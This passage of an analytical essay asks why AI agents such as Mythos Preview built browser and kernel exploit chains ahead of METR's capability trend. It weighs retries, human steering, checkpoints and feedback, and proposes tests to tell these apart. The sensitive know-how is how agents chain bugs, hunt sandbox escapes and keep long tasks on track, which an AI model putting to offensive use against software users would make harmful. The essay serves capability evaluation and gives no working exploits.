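METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours), according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR did not add the model to its chart until May 8, so a forecaster in early April would have had to start from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon.

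The projections in the next table start from April 7, 2026, and double the horizon every four months. The 87-hour figure comes from *Over eight months of progress in two*, which converts Mythos Preview's gain on a general capability index into 2.9 doublings of the horizon in the two months after Opus 4.6's release.

| Starting horizon | One exploit, 176 hours | Whole chain, 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
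| 12 hours (Opus 4.6) | July 2027 | May 2028 |
| 16 hours (METR's minimum for Mythos Preview) | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 55 hours (top of METR's interval) | October 2026 | August 2027 |
| 87 hours (converted from the index) | August 2026 | June 2027 |

A commenter on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* gives METR's latest doubling time at that point as 4.3 months. Using this slightly longer figure would make the second row's first date one month later and its second date two months later. A four-bug chain already existed in April 2026, two years before the date in that row. If that chain doesn't count because people helped with it, and Anthropic's October chain is used instead, the projection was still about 17 months late.

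But the projected dates are for when an agent would succeed in half its attempts, and each of these chains is a single success. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, METR's curve (at a β of 0.6) gives a 2.7% chance of completing a 1,000-hour task in one attempt. If attempts were independent, 26 of them would more likely than not produce at least one chain. A forecaster predicting the date of the first success would therefore have had little reason to be surprised by these chains.

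That answer depends on which curve is used. With the same horizon, Ord's revised model with a k of 0.6 gives a chance of about one in 4,000, and the original constant-hazard model gives less than one in a billion billion. The April chain is strong evidence against using the constant-hazard model to predict when a chain will appear. It is weaker evidence against the model itself, because the model describes one unbroken attempt and Carlini and colleagues built the chain from parts.

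Success rates on a fixed set of targets test the 50% projection better, and they are available for single exploits. By METR's curve, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has an 11% chance of developing a 176-hour exploit. With three tries, its chance is between 11% (if the tries always have the same result) and 30% (if they are independent). Mythos Preview exceeded that range on all three available sets of known bugs.

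| Test | Tries per bug | Successes predicted | Successes observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 Linux kernel bugs | One | 4 | More than 20 |
| 18 Firefox engine patches | Three | 2–5 | 8 |
| 21 Windows kernel patches | Three | 2–6 | 8 |

The Linux result overstates the success rate because Mythos Preview had picked those 40 bugs out of 100 as potentially exploitable. Counting the other 60 as failures leaves a success rate of at least 20%, still above 11%. The Firefox exploits probably needed less than 176 hours of expert work, since they ran only in the engine. The projection therefore underestimated agents' ability to build single exploits, but by much less than the early appearance of a whole chain suggests.

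### Unreported failures and human steering

One possible explanation for the early chains is that people tried many times and reported only what worked. Carlini and colleagues do disclose some failures. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had not managed to exploit any of the kernel's bugs over a network. It also found a serious bug in software that runs virtual machines but could not turn it into an exploit.

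The cost of a successful run can mislead because it leaves out the other runs. One run that found an important OpenBSD bug cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost almost $20,000. Nobody has published a comparable count of runs for the four-bug browser chain or for Anthropic's later Chrome chain. XBOW's $40,000 figure also leaves out its earlier two-month project.

Selective reporting could therefore explain why a chain appeared at all in April, but not the results on known bugs, because those results include failures too.

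Human steering matters more for the whole chains than for those tests. People made important choices in most of the browser chains, and the time they spent is a poor measure of how much those choices helped. The hint that Calif's researchers gave Claude took seconds to write, but it supplied an idea that Claude had failed to find on its own. In the stepwise picture, that is a stage the agent fails however many times it tries.

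XBOW's researchers decided which bugs to combine. If that choice is the hardest part for an agent, XBOW's chain shows mainly that agents can do the rest. Still, agents seem to be needing less help. In three months, the help Pedhapati gave fell from 20 hours to a few nudges, with the later work on a newer version of Chrome. But this was one researcher's experience, the bugs were different, and the July agent had a clearer set of stages to follow.

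### Saved work and fast feedback

XBOW's chain gives the best support for the view that a chain is a series of short tasks. XBOW built it from replaceable parts and kept backups. When it turned out that Google already knew about one of the bugs, the team swapped in another part, and the chain still worked. If the chain had been one long task, losing a bug would probably have meant redoing much of the later work.

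Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the same division in the search for bugs. Mozilla had the model look for sandbox escapes on the assumption that an attacker already controlled the sandboxed process, and the model could alter that process's code to imitate the attacker. The model could therefore work on the second half of a chain without building the first.

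Sol Ultra's July run suggests that an agent doesn't need to remember how it reached each stage. The lead agent filled its working memory 33 times, each time replacing the contents with a summary that was on average 93% shorter. It recovered the details from reports, test scripts and logs it had saved. It also gave about 70% of the investigation to 74 helper agents and checked their results.

Pedhapati also saved Opus 4.6's progress between sessions in April, but the model still lost track of what it had tried and returned to dead ends. Sol Medium also kept returning to failed approaches, although it had the same targets and stages as Sol Ultra. Checkpoints seem to help once an agent is good enough to use them, so their effect is hard to separate from that of a better model.

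In the earlier example of a 176-hour exploit with eight verified stages, an agent needed a horizon of about 16 hours for a 50% chance of success. That matches METR's minimum estimate of Mythos Preview's horizon. The match is encouraging for the stepwise view but can't confirm it, because the example's stages and retries were invented.

Fast feedback is closely related to checkpoints. Pedhapati argues that exploit development suits language models because it has a clear goal and many intermediate states that an agent can measure. Memory bugs are especially easy to check because standard tools report the faulty access. When Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla such bugs found by Opus 4.6, all 112 were real.

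But METR's tasks are also scored automatically, so clear goals alone can't explain why exploits arrived ahead of METR's trend. The explanation works only if an agent gets more feedback during exploit work than during METR's tasks. In Xiao and colleagues' Windows setup, for example, the agent learned after each test whether and how the kernel had crashed.

### Human time that may be too high

The projected date would also be too late if the chains took experts much less than 1,000 hours. But an agent with a 16-hour horizon would have even odds of building a chain only if the chain took an expert 16 hours, about one-sixtieth of the reference length. None of the builders' estimates is close to that.

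Dolan-Gavitt says that before language models, a Chrome chain took a team of four around six to nine months. Counting six months as 1,000 hours per person, that is 4,000 to 6,000 hours of labor. The serial part of the work is shorter, but at least the 1,000 to 1,500 hours each person worked. Calif estimates six months to a year for a top firm working essentially full time. Both companies have an interest in making the speedup look large, and neither timed anyone, but their estimates would have to be very far off to close the gap. The gap would be even wider if measured, as METR does, in the hours a newcomer would need.

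The single exploits are better explained by overestimates of how long they would take a human. Nearly a third of the exploits in RAND's study took a week or less to develop, and an agent that can choose among many bugs will tend to finish the easy ones. METR's curve would match the Linux result if the typical exploit in that set took an expert at most 16 hours. That is below the plausible range given earlier for one exploit, but believable for bugs the model chose.

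### A sudden gain in exploit ability

Exploit development improved much more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than METR's trend would predict. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the March test on Firefox's engine, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, compared with two for Opus 4.6. They don't say how many attempts the new test included, and the 181 successes may not involve many different bugs.

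Xiao and colleagues' test allows a fairer comparison because both models had three tries on the same 18 Firefox patches. Mythos Preview exploited eight and Opus 4.6 exploited one. On METR's curve, that difference equals about 4.4 doublings of the horizon, or more than 17 months of growth at four months per doubling. METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. That is a difference of 0.4 doublings, or 2.2 if Mythos Preview's true horizon was at the top of METR's interval. The size of the gain on the Firefox test is very uncertain because Opus 4.6 succeeded only once, but the gain is still hard to reconcile with METR's figures.

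One possible explanation for a gain of this size is that Mythos Preview improved greatly at everything and METR's suite had too few hard tasks to show it. The 87-hour estimate assumes something like this. A different commenter on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* got a lower estimate of 34 hours by converting a score on a software benchmark, but had little confidence in the method.

Alternatively, the gain may have been larger in exploit development than elsewhere. The newer version of Mythos Preview did about as well on AISI's 14-hour network range as an agent with a 22-hour horizon would. As late as November, the best public model METR had measured had a horizon of 27 hours. Both figures make 87 hours in April look too high, although METR used different tasks in November and Mythos Preview was not public.

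Cloudflare's tests also suggest a gain in a particular skill, the ability to join bugs into working exploits. Mythos Preview could do this when the company ran it on more than 50 of its own code repositories, while earlier models had found many of the same kinds of bugs but left the chains unfinished, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare says Anthropic's Mythos Preview finds exploit chains*.

Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for exploit development, and they attribute its ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A general improvement can still have a sudden effect if a chain needs several skills and the model lacked only one. Z.ai did train GLM 5.3 on cyber tasks, which could make exploit ability grow at a different pace from general software ability.

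A specific gain in exploit ability best explains the results on known bugs. Help from people and many attempts probably explain much of the timing of the first browser chain. Checkpoints likely contributed to both. Overestimates of human time are the least convincing explanation for whole chains.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different result if evaluators change one part of the work and keep the rest the same.

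| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Many attempts | Choose the targets in advance and publish every attempt | Only a few percent of attempts produce a chain |
| Human steering | Restart runs just before a person stepped in, without the advice | Agents stay stuck |
| Checkpoints | Give agents the same token budget with and without saved work | Success falls sharply without it |
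| Fast feedback | Keep saved work but withhold test results until the end | Success falls even with saved work |
| Overestimated human time | Time specialists on the same bugs, including failures | They need tens of hours, not hundreds |
| Sudden gain in exploit ability | Run old and new models on both software tasks and exploits | Exploit success jumps while the software horizon grows as usual |

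Some of this would require little new work. Xiao and colleagues started their Firefox exploit attempts from a saved crash. Repeating the attempts without the crash, on the same total budget, would show how much that starting point helps. Companies that have built chains could publish how many attempts failed and when people stepped in, without revealing how the exploits work.

Measuring how long specialists take to build exploit chains would be the most expensive test, because a fair sample of whole chains could take years of expert labor. Evaluators could time single stages instead, but they would also have to time people joining the stages, a step for which XBOW and Calif still relied on human judgment.
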